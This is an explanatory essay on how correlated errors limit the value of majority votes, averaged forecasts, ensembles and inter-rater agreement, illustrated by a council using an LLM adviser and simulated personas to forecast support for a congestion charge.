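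The council's 560 yeses can therefore be quite informative about which answer the model tends to give from the evidence it has, but much less informative about whether that answer is right. If the personas read the evidence independently, a split this far from 500 would hardly ever occur by chance, so the officials could be fairly confident of the model's tendency. Running 10,000 personas would make them surer of that tendency, but no surer that the evidence is right about this city. If the adviser relies on the same evidence, the same limit applies to its yes.

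Letting the personas debate, as one system described earlier does, probably wouldn't help much either. Deliberation can make people more accurate when they share sources that the others lacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups whose members already know and think much the same things gain little from it. Personas from one model have few sources of their own to share. A telephone survey of 200 residents would add evidence from outside the pool.

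### Accurate on average, wrong on some questions

Condorcet's theorem still doesn't apply if we hold every common cause fixed. The voters are then independent given the evidence, but they are no longer accurate on every kind of question. In the example above, voters facing misleading evidence are right only 30% of the time, so a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

If we hold only the truth fixed, the voters are right 62% of the time, which satisfies the accuracy assumption, but their errors are correlated. Holding the evidence fixed as well makes their errors independent, but their accuracy then falls below one half on a fifth of the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Realistic decisions almost never satisfy both assumptions when the same facts are held fixed for each.

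In *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proposed a theorem that avoids the dilemma by weakening the second assumption. The voters must be independent once their common causes are fixed, and they must all have the same accuracy in any given set of circumstances. That accuracy may fall below 50% in some circumstances, but accuracy of 70% must be at least as common as accuracy of 30%, 55% at least as common as 45%, and so on for every pair that adds up to 100%.

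Majority accuracy then still rises with group size, but usually towards a limit below 100%. That limit is the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. In the example, individual accuracy is 70% on four fifths of questions and 30% on the rest, so the condition holds and the limit is 80%.

This result is much more believable than Condorcet's, but its condition is easy to overlook, and average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee it. Suppose personas are right 95% of the time on the fifth of questions that resemble a famous case, and 45% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 55%, the same as in the first row of the Condorcet table. But a majority vote of eleven personas is right only 49% of the time, a vote of 101 about 33%, and a vote of 1,001 about 20%. Accuracy falls because each persona is slightly more likely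 to be wrong than right on most questions, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those questions.

This seems a more serious worry for the simulated public than the 80% ceiling. A language model could easily be very accurate on a few well-documented charges and lean slightly towards yes everywhere else, including in cities where most residents will say no. An average score over many past questions wouldn't reveal this, so the council would need to know how the scores vary between kinds of cities.

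Ladha had reached a related result in 1993 by a different method, treating the voters as interchangeable, so that only the number of yes votes matters and not who cast them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a large group of interchangeable voters behaves as if its members were independent but shared an accuracy that varies from question to question. Pivato notes that one can interpret this varying accuracy as a common source of information. Personas sampled at random from one list are interchangeable before the officials look at their descriptions, so Ladha's model describes them fairly well.

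### When unanimity is a warning

In Dietrich and List's model, extra agreement eventually stops adding support for the verdict but never counts against it, though sometimes it should. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied one such case in *Too good to be true*, police line-ups in which every witness picks the same suspect.

They took their error rates from an experiment on eyewitnesses. A witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a small chance that the police had run the line-up badly, for instance by choosing other participants who didn't resemble the culprit. In that case every witness picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, the model gives these probabilities:

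| Unanimous witnesses | No bad line-ups | 1 in 10,000 bad | 1 in 100 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one line-up in 100 is biased, confidence that the suspect is guilty peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three. Good witnesses still fail to identify a guilty suspect about half the time, so ten identifications in a row would be very surprising in a fair line-up but quite ordinary in a biased one.

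Confidence falls here because the hidden failure produces more agreement (90%) than the truth does in a fair line-up (52%). In the shared-evidence example, confidence levels off instead, because 70% of voters follow the evidence whether it is good or misleading. The council can therefore treat a unanimous simulated public as suspicious if real residents would never be unanimous.

Suppose each persona says yes with probability 60% in cities where most residents will support the charge and 40% in cities where they won't. Suppose also that in one city out of 100, whatever its residents think, a fault in the prompt makes every persona say yes with probability 99%. Starting from even odds, seven yeses out of ten raise the probability of majority support to 84%, and nine raise it to 94%, but ten raise it to only 62%. The near-unanimous approval of AI policies among the simulated Canadians described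 earlier should raise the suspicion of a similar fault.

The council's 56% doesn't show this warning sign, but that is only slightly reassuring. A model's errors can also produce a realistic-looking split, for instance if it relies on stereotypes about drivers and cyclists.

Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges, needed at least 13 votes to convict but acquitted the defendant if the vote for guilt was unanimous. In their model of such a trial, which assumes a 1% chance of biased proceedings, guilt is almost certain when 17 judges vote for it but only about 59% likely when all 23 do. They stress that the exact probabilities are unlikely to be right, because the judges talked to one another and the strength of the bias is a guess.

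The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions about bad line-ups. If bad line-ups were more likely when the suspect was guilty, confidence would settle above 50%. The model also assumes that witnesses in a bad line-up do no better than chance. If they did slightly better, confidence would dip and then slowly climb back towards certainty as more of them testified.

Software offers a cleaner example because engineers know some of the failure rates. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent runs should reduce the risk to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error can make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. That exceeds the risk remaining after about 21 runs, so the other 43 add almost no assurance.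 Running the simulated public's script a second time has the same limitation.

### When larger groups still help

Large groups can still help. In the shared-evidence example, going from one voter to 101 raises accuracy from 62% to 80%, a big improvement for a council that would otherwise ask one persona. If the dependence between voters is weak enough, Condorcet's original conclusion still holds.

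Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extended this to many other voting rules and to questions with more than two answers. The main condition is that the average covariance between voters' errors, given the truth, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The voters' average accuracy may decline, provided it doesn't decline too fast.

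When the average pairwise correlation φ is close to zero, it is enough to show that the majority of a very large group is reliable. If the voters have 70% accuracy and the average φ is 0.01, a standard inequality for variances guarantees that the majority is right at least 95% of the time, wherever the correlation comes from. At φ = 0.09 the guarantee drops to 68%, which is consistent with all three crowds in the earlier table. The same average also determines the group's effective number, which is the number of independent voters that would give an equally precise result.

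Pivato's condition is plausible for people who mostly influence their friends and neighbours. If each voter in a city of 100,000 makes errors that have a correlation of 0.4 with those of 50 acquaintances and are uncorrelated with everyone else's, the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.0002. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. Pivato shows that the condition can hold even in networks where a few people have very many contacts, and that it still holds after voters discuss the question if nobody becomes too influential. Negative correlation helps further because voters' errors tend to cancel, which Pivato counts in favour of a free press and adversarial trials.

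Kaniovski and Zaigraev modelled juries whose members learn over time but also drift towards consensus. With their baseline settings, juries of three or five end up less accurate than one person learning alone, while larger juries can end up more accurate.

This optimism applies better to a survey of real residents than to a simulated public. Residents share newspapers and a mayor, so their average correlation won't vanish, but much of what they know about their own commutes and bills is separate. Personas from a single model all share that model, and adding more of them doesn't lower the average correlation, because each new persona is as correlated with the others as the first two were with each other.

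If officials try to break the dependence by using several models, the way they count the votes matters. Pivato's survey credits Owen (1986) with observing that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can beat a direct one when voters fall into correlated blocks. Suppose one model plays 600 personas and two others play 200 each, each model is right 70% of the time, personas from the same model always give the same answer, and the three models' errors are independent. A direct count repeats the first model's answer and is right 70% of the time, while one vote per model is right 78.4% of the time. That gain depends on different language models making different mistakes, which can only be checked by measuring how often they err together.

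## How many independent predictors is a correlated group worth?

Suppose the officials now ask each of the 1,000 personas what percentage of residents will support the congestion charge six months after it starts. Each forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the officials average all 1,000. The typical error of the average would be only 0.3 points if the errors were independent, but it can be many times larger if they are correlated.

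Write σ for the typical error of one forecast (its standard deviation) and ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two. For errors scored only as right or wrong, ρ is the same thing as φ. When we add up n errors, the variance of the total consists of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ², one for every ordered pair. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

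variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The right-hand side also equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding forecasts shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first.

An average of m independent forecasts has variance σ²/m, so the correlated group is as precise as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts, which is its effective number. If ρ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group.

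| ρ | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts | Limit | Typical error of the average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none | 0.3 points |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes 1,000 forecasts worth fewer than 20 independent ones. The first members of a group provide most of that value. A group reaches half its limit with 1/ρ − 1 members and 90% of it with nine times as many, which at ρ = 0.05 means 19 and 171. The remaining 829 forecasts raise the effective number only from 18 to 19.6.

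Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ a design effect. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) credits the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Pollsters need it because they often interview people in clusters. If a firm interviews 20 residents on each of 50 streets, and answers from the same street have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 1,000 interviews are then as precise as 513 independent ones. Personas from one model are more like 1,000 residents of a single street, for whom the design effect is about 51.

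Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for experts and other sources with normally distributed errors. They found that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low", and that the value of adding more sources can fall quickly. The factor also appears in machine learning, where it applies to the error above the unavoidable minimum. According to Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Tumer and Ghosh derived it in the 1990s for programs that estimate the probability of each possible label and then average their estimates. Kuncheva and Whitaker warn that the derivation treats a program's estimates for different labels as independent, which is impossible because they must add up to 1.

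If the error sizes are equal, the effective number can be calculated from the average correlation over all pairs, even when the pairs have different correlations. Suppose two personas from the same model have a correlation of 0.4, and two from different models 0.1. With 200 personas from each of five models, the average correlation is 0.16 and the effective number is 6.2. A single persona from each of the five models already gives 3.6, which is more than 1,000 personas from one model can give. Li and colleagues estimate that 32 real models are worth only about two effective votes.

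The effective number describes the precision of an average, but it can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. The three large crowds compared in the previous section all have an effective number of about 11. The majority of eleven independent voters with the same 70% individual accuracy is right 92% of the time, but the crowds' majorities were right anywhere from 70% to 97% of the time.

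### Why the spread of the forecasts doesn't reveal ρ

If the personas' errors were independent, the officials could estimate the precision of the average by dividing the standard deviation of the forecasts by √1,000. This method fails when errors are correlated, because an error that every persona shares moves all the forecasts together and adds nothing to the variation among them. In a large group, the expected variance among the forecasts is about (1 − ρ)σ².

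Here are three simulated publics whose forecasts would look equally varied:

| Typical error of one forecast | ρ | Standard deviation among the forecasts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 points | 0 | 7.7 points | 0.24 points |
| 10 points | 0.4 | 7.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 17.3 points | 0.8 | 7.7 points | 15.5 points |

The usual calculation gives 0.24 points in every row. To find out which row applies, the officials would need forecasts for many cities where they know the eventual level of support.

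### A bias that every member shares

Even a correct ρ can leave out a large error. Suppose every persona's forecast is on average 6 points too high in every city. Correlation measures how errors vary together around their own averages, so this constant bias doesn't affect ρ. If the rest of each persona's error is independent, ρ is 0 and the effective number is 1,000, but the personas' average forecast will still be about 6 points too high.

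A bias b, shared by every member, adds b² to the mean squared error of the average:

mean squared error = b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Increasing n does not reduce b². With b = 6, σ = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the average of 1,000 forecasts has a typical error of 6.4 points, and so does the average of a million. The same problem occurs with yes-or-no answers. If 1,000 personas are each right only 45% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, their effective number is 1,000, but their majority answer is almost always wrong.

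Whether a shared error counts as bias or as correlation depends on the class of questions. Suppose 1,000 personas make forecasts that are 6 points too high in small cities and 6 points too low in large ones, and each persona also has an independent error of 8 points. Among small cities alone, they have a bias of 6 points, ρ = 0 and an effective number of 1,000. Across equal numbers of small and large cities, the bias averages out to zero, but the shared error now varies between cities, which raises ρ to 0.36 and lowers the effective number to 2.8. The personas' average forecast misses by about 6 points in both cases. An effective number therefore means little without the bias and the class of questions.

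A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it against known outcomes. The officials, for example, can subtract 6 points. Shared errors that change from question to question are harder to remove. Li and colleagues had 32 language models label short texts, for instance by whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, they compared the panel's mix of labels with the labels of 100 people. A constant bias accounted for 11.3%, 4.8% and 0.1% of the panel's squared error on three tasks. The rest varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount would have helped little.

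### When the best weight is negative

Equal weights are best when every member has the same error size and every pair has the same correlation. The adviser and the simulated public may have errors of different sizes. In the earlier example, with forecasts of 54% and 60% and typical errors of 5 and 10 points, the best estimate at a correlation of 0.8 was 52%, below both forecasts.

To see why, put a weight w on the worse forecast and 1 − w on the better one. With error sizes σ₁ for the better and σ₂ for the worse, and no bias in either, the combination has variance

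(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the worse forecast:

w = σ₁(σ₁ − ρσ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless the gap never changes. This means w has the same sign as σ₁ − ρσ₂, and is negative whenever ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger, which here is 5/10, or 0.5.

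| ρ | Best weight on the simulated public | Best estimate | Typical error of the best estimate | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 55.2% | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 54% | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 52% | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |

Because the public's forecast has a negative weight, we can use the gap between the two forecasts to correct the adviser's. At ρ = 0.8, if the simulated public's forecast is 6 points above the adviser's, we should expect the adviser's to be about 2 points too high.

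The simulated public lowers the typical error from 5 points to 4.5 at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.8, although at 0.8 the officials have to give it a negative weight. The only correlation at which it doesn't reduce the error is 0.5.

All this requires knowing the correlation well, and the officials rarely will. If they assume ρ = 0.8 and the true figure is 0.5, their typical error is 5.8 points, so they would have done better to use the adviser alone. If the true figure is 0, their typical error rises to 7.5 points. A cautious alternative is to forbid negative weights. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) did this when combining neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and noted that a network too closely correlated with the others can then get a weight of zero.

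### Diversity when the group averages its forecasts

Krogh and Vedelsby observed that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them. They made the point exact with an identity that holds for any set of numerical predictions and any true value:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from their average.

The last term, the spread, measures the group's diversity. Suppose three forecasts of support are 50%, 56% and 62%, and the true figure is 52%. The members' errors are −2, 4 and 10 points, so their mean squared error is (4 + 16 + 100)/3 = 40. The average forecast is 56%, and the members lie 6, 0 and 6 points from it, so the spread is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. The identity gives 40 − 24 = 16, which is the square of the average's 4-point error.

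Two other trios, with the same true figure of 52%, show what the spread can and can't do:

| Forecasts | Average | Mean squared error of the members | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 56, 62 | 56 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 61, 62, 63 | 62 | 100.7 | 0.7 | 100 |
| 32, 56, 80 | 56 | 400 | 384 | 16 |

The trio in the middle row agrees closely and is 10 points off. The last trio is sixteen times as diverse as the first, but its average is no more accurate, because its members' error increases by the same amount as their diversity.

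The spread is useful because it can be calculated without knowing the true answer. Since a squared error can't be negative, the members' mean squared error is always at least as large as the spread. A wide spread therefore proves that the members' errors are large on average, but a narrow spread is compatible with errors of any size. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that low disagreement doesn't necessarily mean low error.

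The researchers used the asymmetry in an experiment in which five networks learned a simple step-shaped curve from examples added one at a time. Before adding each example, they drew 800 random points and asked for the true value at the point where the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better this way than from random examples. By analogy, a council with money for a few surveys could run them in the districts where its forecasts differ most. This would miss any district where all the forecasts are wrong in the same way.

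The identity describes one set of predictions. A related formula, which Ueda and Nakano published in 1996, describes what to expect on a given question if developers trained the whole group again and again on fresh data:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n)(average covariance).

This is the earlier formula for a biased, correlated group, without the assumption that all members are alike. It also shows that averaging reduces bias when members' biases are in opposite directions. If one forecaster is 6 points too high and another is 6 points too low, their average bias is zero, but if both are 6 points too high, it is still 6 points.

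Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended these results to many other ways of scoring predictions. Their general form is

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity,

plus any noise in the answers themselves. Here bias is already in the units of the loss, so for squared error it means the members' squared biases, averaged. The formula holds only if the method of combining the predictions suits the loss. Squared error, for example, requires an ordinary average.

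Diversity is subtracted in the formula for the loss, but increasing it reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. Changes that raise diversity often raise them too, so Wood and colleagues reject the popular view that more diversity is always better. In one of their experiments on recognising handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones, but the ensembles of larger networks did better because each network was more accurate.

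Adding members also improves a group only up to a limit. If all the members come from the same family of models and differ only by chance, for instance in which examples they saw, diversity can at most cancel their variance, and their bias remains in full. On a standard set of California house prices, 30 decision trees trained on random resamples of the data had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which the trees' average bias made up about 0.28. Thousands more trees could have removed only the remaining 0.02 or so.

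Personas from one language model are in a similar position, although their different prompts may let some of their biases cancel. Combining members from different families can reduce bias as well as variance if their biases differ.

### Diversity when the group votes

The spread identity fails for majority votes, where a prediction is simply right or wrong. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived the version that does hold for yes-or-no questions:

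majority's error rate = members' average error rate − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of members who dissent from a correct majority, averaged over all questions, with a zero for each question the majority gets wrong. Bad diversity is the share who dissent from a wrong majority, averaged in the same way. Brown and Kuncheva explain the difference in terms of wasted votes. When the majority is right, a dissenter does no harm, and a unanimous vote wastes correct votes that the group could have used on other questions, but when the majority is wrong, every correct vote is wasted.

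With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the arrangement of their errors makes an enormous difference:

| Arrangement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical voters | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Independent voters | 14.4% | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| Exactly two right on 90% of questions, none on the rest | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| All right on 40% of questions, exactly one on the rest | 0 | 20% | 60% |

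The last group disagrees on 60% of questions and is wrong far more often than three identical voters who never disagree.

Nobody can separate good diversity from bad without knowing which majorities were right. Brown and Kuncheva's formula has this limitation, and Wood and colleagues proved that every other formula does too. If predictions count only as right or wrong, the gain from combining them depends on the true answers, however the votes are combined. So for the council's yes-or-no question, the amount of disagreement among the personas can't show whether that disagreement helps.

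Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how well ten common measures of diversity predict the benefit of a majority vote. They began with artificial teams of three, five or nine voters, all about equally accurate, with roughly the same dependence between every pair. For these teams, the measures predicted the majority's gain over the best member very well, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value.

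They then dropped the condition that every pair be equally dependent and listed all 563 ways in which three voters can each get exactly 18 of 30 questions right. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. In one of these arrangements the average φ is −0.06, which should favor the majority, but the majority gets only 17 questions right, one fewer than each voter alone.

Finally, Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 real teams of three programs that classified breast tumours as benign or malignant, with each program using different measurements. For majority votes, the correlations between diversity and gain ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in size, and for two of the ten diversity measures, less diversity went with a larger gain. They concluded that the diversity measures had no useful predictive value in that experiment. They also noted that the gains were small, which would make any relationship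 hard to detect.

Durrant and Lim (2020) dispute the conclusion that there is no clear link between diversity and ensemble accuracy, based on extensive experiments reported in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*. Part of the conflict may come from what researchers vary. When Wood and colleagues varied only the number of models in an ensemble, diversity explained over 99% of the variation in its gain. When they kept the number of decision trees at ten and varied the trees' complexity, diversity explained about 59%, because the accuracy of the individual trees was also changing. Diversity is therefore a better guide to whether to enlarge a group than to which of two different groups is better.

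### Four judges whose diversity and error both rise

Such failures can occur even when members are equally accurate and there are no strange patterns of negative correlation, as an example constructed by Li and colleagues shows. In it, four judges (models that assign a label to each item) evaluate items on which people divide exactly evenly between two labels. The goal is for the panel's labels to show the same even split.

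They compared two panels of four judges each. In panel A, the judges form two pairs. The two judges in each pair always give the same answer, and the pairs are uncorrelated with each other. In panel B, any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. All eight judges have the same individual error, and none favours either label overall.

The measure of diversity is the participation ratio, which for n judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average of the squared correlations. The formula for the effective number is the same except that it averages the correlations without squaring them.

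| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average squared correlation | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 16/7, or 2.29 |
| Effective number | 2 | 1.6 |
| Squared error of the panel | 1/4 | 5/16 |

Panel B has 14% more measured diversity than panel A but also 25% more error. This happens because the diversity measure squares the correlations, which leaves panel A's at 1 and 0 but cuts panel B's from 0.5 to 0.25. As a result, many moderate correlations score as more diverse than a few perfect ones. The error of an average depends on the unsquared correlations, and the effective number correctly falls from A to B.

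In a set of 16 items with these correlations, Panel A is unanimous on eight items and splits two against two on the other eight, where it matches the people exactly. Panel B can be unanimous on ten items and split evenly on only six, yet it is the more diverse panel by the participation ratio.

The mismatch in this artificial example also occurs among real models. Li and colleagues drew thousands of panels from their 32 models and ranked panels of the same size, once by participation ratio and once by how closely they matched the human labels. The correlations between the two rankings were about 0.96 to 0.98 on one task but 0.22 to 0.42 on another. They were lower on the second task mainly because the models in the more diverse panels were individually further from the human labels.

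Diversity did help when the researchers also chose panels for accuracy. They started with the five and the seven most accurate models on each of four datasets and searched for better panels by replacing at most two models. In all eight cases they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had an effective size at least 25% larger, by a measure based on the participation ratio. On one dataset they replaced the models ranked first and fourth out of 32 with those ranked 30th and 32nd, and accuracy still rose by a quarter of a percentage point. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. The search also needed human labels for every item, which the council doesn't have for its own question.

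## Can raters agree closely and all be wrong?

People who have no answer key often report how closely their raters agree. Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently raters or repeated measurements give the same answer, but not validity, which is how well an answer matches what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a city has received 100 letters about its congestion charge, and two raters sort them by whether the writer supports or opposes it. Both raters assume that anyone who complains about the price opposes the charge. Officials then telephone all 100 writers and find that 75 support it. Twenty of those supporters had complained about the price because they wanted a discount for shift workers, so both raters counted them as opponents. Each rater also misread letters from five other supporters, but not the same five.

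| | Rater B: supports | Rater B: opposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supports | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: opposes | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 letters. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects this figure for the agreement we would expect by chance. Each rater wrote "supports" on half the letters. If they had handed out their labels at random, both would have written "supports" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the letters and "opposes" on another 25%, for 50% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

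κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

That is a good score. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) cites 0.60 as one common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts ask for 0.80. The telephone calls give a much worse picture:

| Writers | Letters | Both raters right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters who complained about the price | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
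| Other supporters | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Opponents | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 |

Each rater is right on 70 + 5 = 75 letters. Someone who marked every letter "supports" without opening any would also be right on 75. Either rater would tell the council that half the writers support the charge, but three quarters do.

Language models that grade other models' answers can also agree closely and share mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, individual model judges agreed with human annotators on which answers were correct, with a kappa of about 0.8. The judges also agreed closely with one another, and they shared about two thirds of their errors.

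### What chance correction removes

Kappa removes only the agreement that raters would reach if each applied labels at random at their usual rate. The two raters' rule about prices is not random, so the 20 letters they both got wrong count towards kappa just as the 70 they both got right do.

Error consistency, the measure that Goel and colleagues start from, corrects for the raters' accuracies instead. Two raters with 75% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 62.5% of letters, so error consistency here is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73, which is also φ. The same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80, which looks reassuring, and a φ of 0.73, which is worrying because it means the raters tend to be wrong on the same letters.

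Kappa can also be low when raters are accurate. Suppose 90% of the letters come from supporters, and two raters are each right 95% of the time with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of letters, but because both write "supports" so often, they would agree on 75.9% by chance, and kappa is only 0.61. These raters are far more accurate than the pair with a kappa of 0.80.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) credits Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) with documenting the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.41, although the figures imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 88% of the time. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85 on the same answers. Both statistics measure agreement, so neither shows whether the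 annotators were right.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends chance correction to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha is also 0.80 for the two raters of the letters, and it too does not reveal errors that the raters share.

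Even a much higher agreement score can be unsafe if the remaining errors mostly favor the same side. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often model judges produce false positives, such as finding a difference between two equally good systems. For ratings on a scale, the risk was worst at levels conventionally called "almost perfect" agreement, and for most agreement measures it returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge that slightly prefers one system's style can agree with people on nearly every item, but over many items that preference adds up to a clear win for that system.

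### Reliability limits validity but doesn't guarantee it

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, divides an observed score X into a stable part T and a random error E:

X = T + E.

T is the average score a rater would give an item over endless repetitions. If E is uncorrelated with T, the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in X that comes from T, var(T)/var(X).

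Nobody can repeat a rating endlessly, so researchers estimate r from two ratings of each item. If both ratings have the same T, and their errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other, then their covariance is var(T) and their correlation is r.

Reliability limits how closely a score can follow the truth, Y. As long as the random error has nothing to do with Y, the covariance of X and Y comes entirely from T, and it can't exceed the standard deviation of T times that of Y. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

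correlation of X with the truth ≤ √r.

A reliability of 0.25 means the correlation with the truth can't exceed 0.5, however well designed the test is. A reliability of 0.80 allows a correlation of up to 0.89, but the actual correlation can be lower. If we score "supports" as 1 and "opposes" as 0, the two raters' labels correlate at 0.80 with each other but only 0.58 with what the writers told officials.

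This way of estimating r fails when raters share errors, because it counts anything they have in common as part of T. Suppose each rating is the sum of the truth, an error both raters share, and an error unique to that rater, all uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between the raters is then the share of the variance that comes from the truth and the shared error combined.

| Variance from the truth | From shared error | From separate errors | Correlation between raters | Ceiling this implies | Actual correlation with the truth |
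|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.32 |

A researcher who has only the ratings can't tell these rows apart without further assumptions.

Larger panels make reliability look even better. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.57 for a single annotator's grade, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable, but a reliability of 0.80 for the panel's average grade. Averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share, so two very large panels in the middle row of the table would have a correlation of almost 1 with each other but no more than 0.79 with the truth.

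Some reliability statistics need only one rater. KR-20, for example, estimates reliability from how strongly the answers to items on a yes-or-no checklist correlate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a checklist filled in by a language model. If the model repeats an error across many items for the same response, the error merges with the real differences between responses, and no statistic calculated from that combined variation can separate the two. Independent errors normally lower KR-20, but clustered errors could offset that drop on a real set of responses.

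### Two measures that share a method

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) placed reliability and validity on one continuum: reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Any score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method, such as the form of the questions or a rater's habits, so two measures that share a method can agree because of the method.

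Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. They found that published tests often failed this comparison.

In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on traits such as courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy were reliable, at 0.82, but they correlated 0.74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty and only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Perhaps the children were mostly rating how much they liked each other.

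The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28 for courtesy. The ceiling on the correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.48. The observed correlation of 0.13 is still far below that, but a poor second method can make a good first one look worse than it is.

The adviser and the simulated public share a method, since a language model produces both answers. Their agreement on the congestion charge is therefore closer to a reliability check than to a validity check. Using another company's model for the simulated public would make the two answers more independent and bring the comparison somewhat closer to a validity check. How much closer depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same questions.

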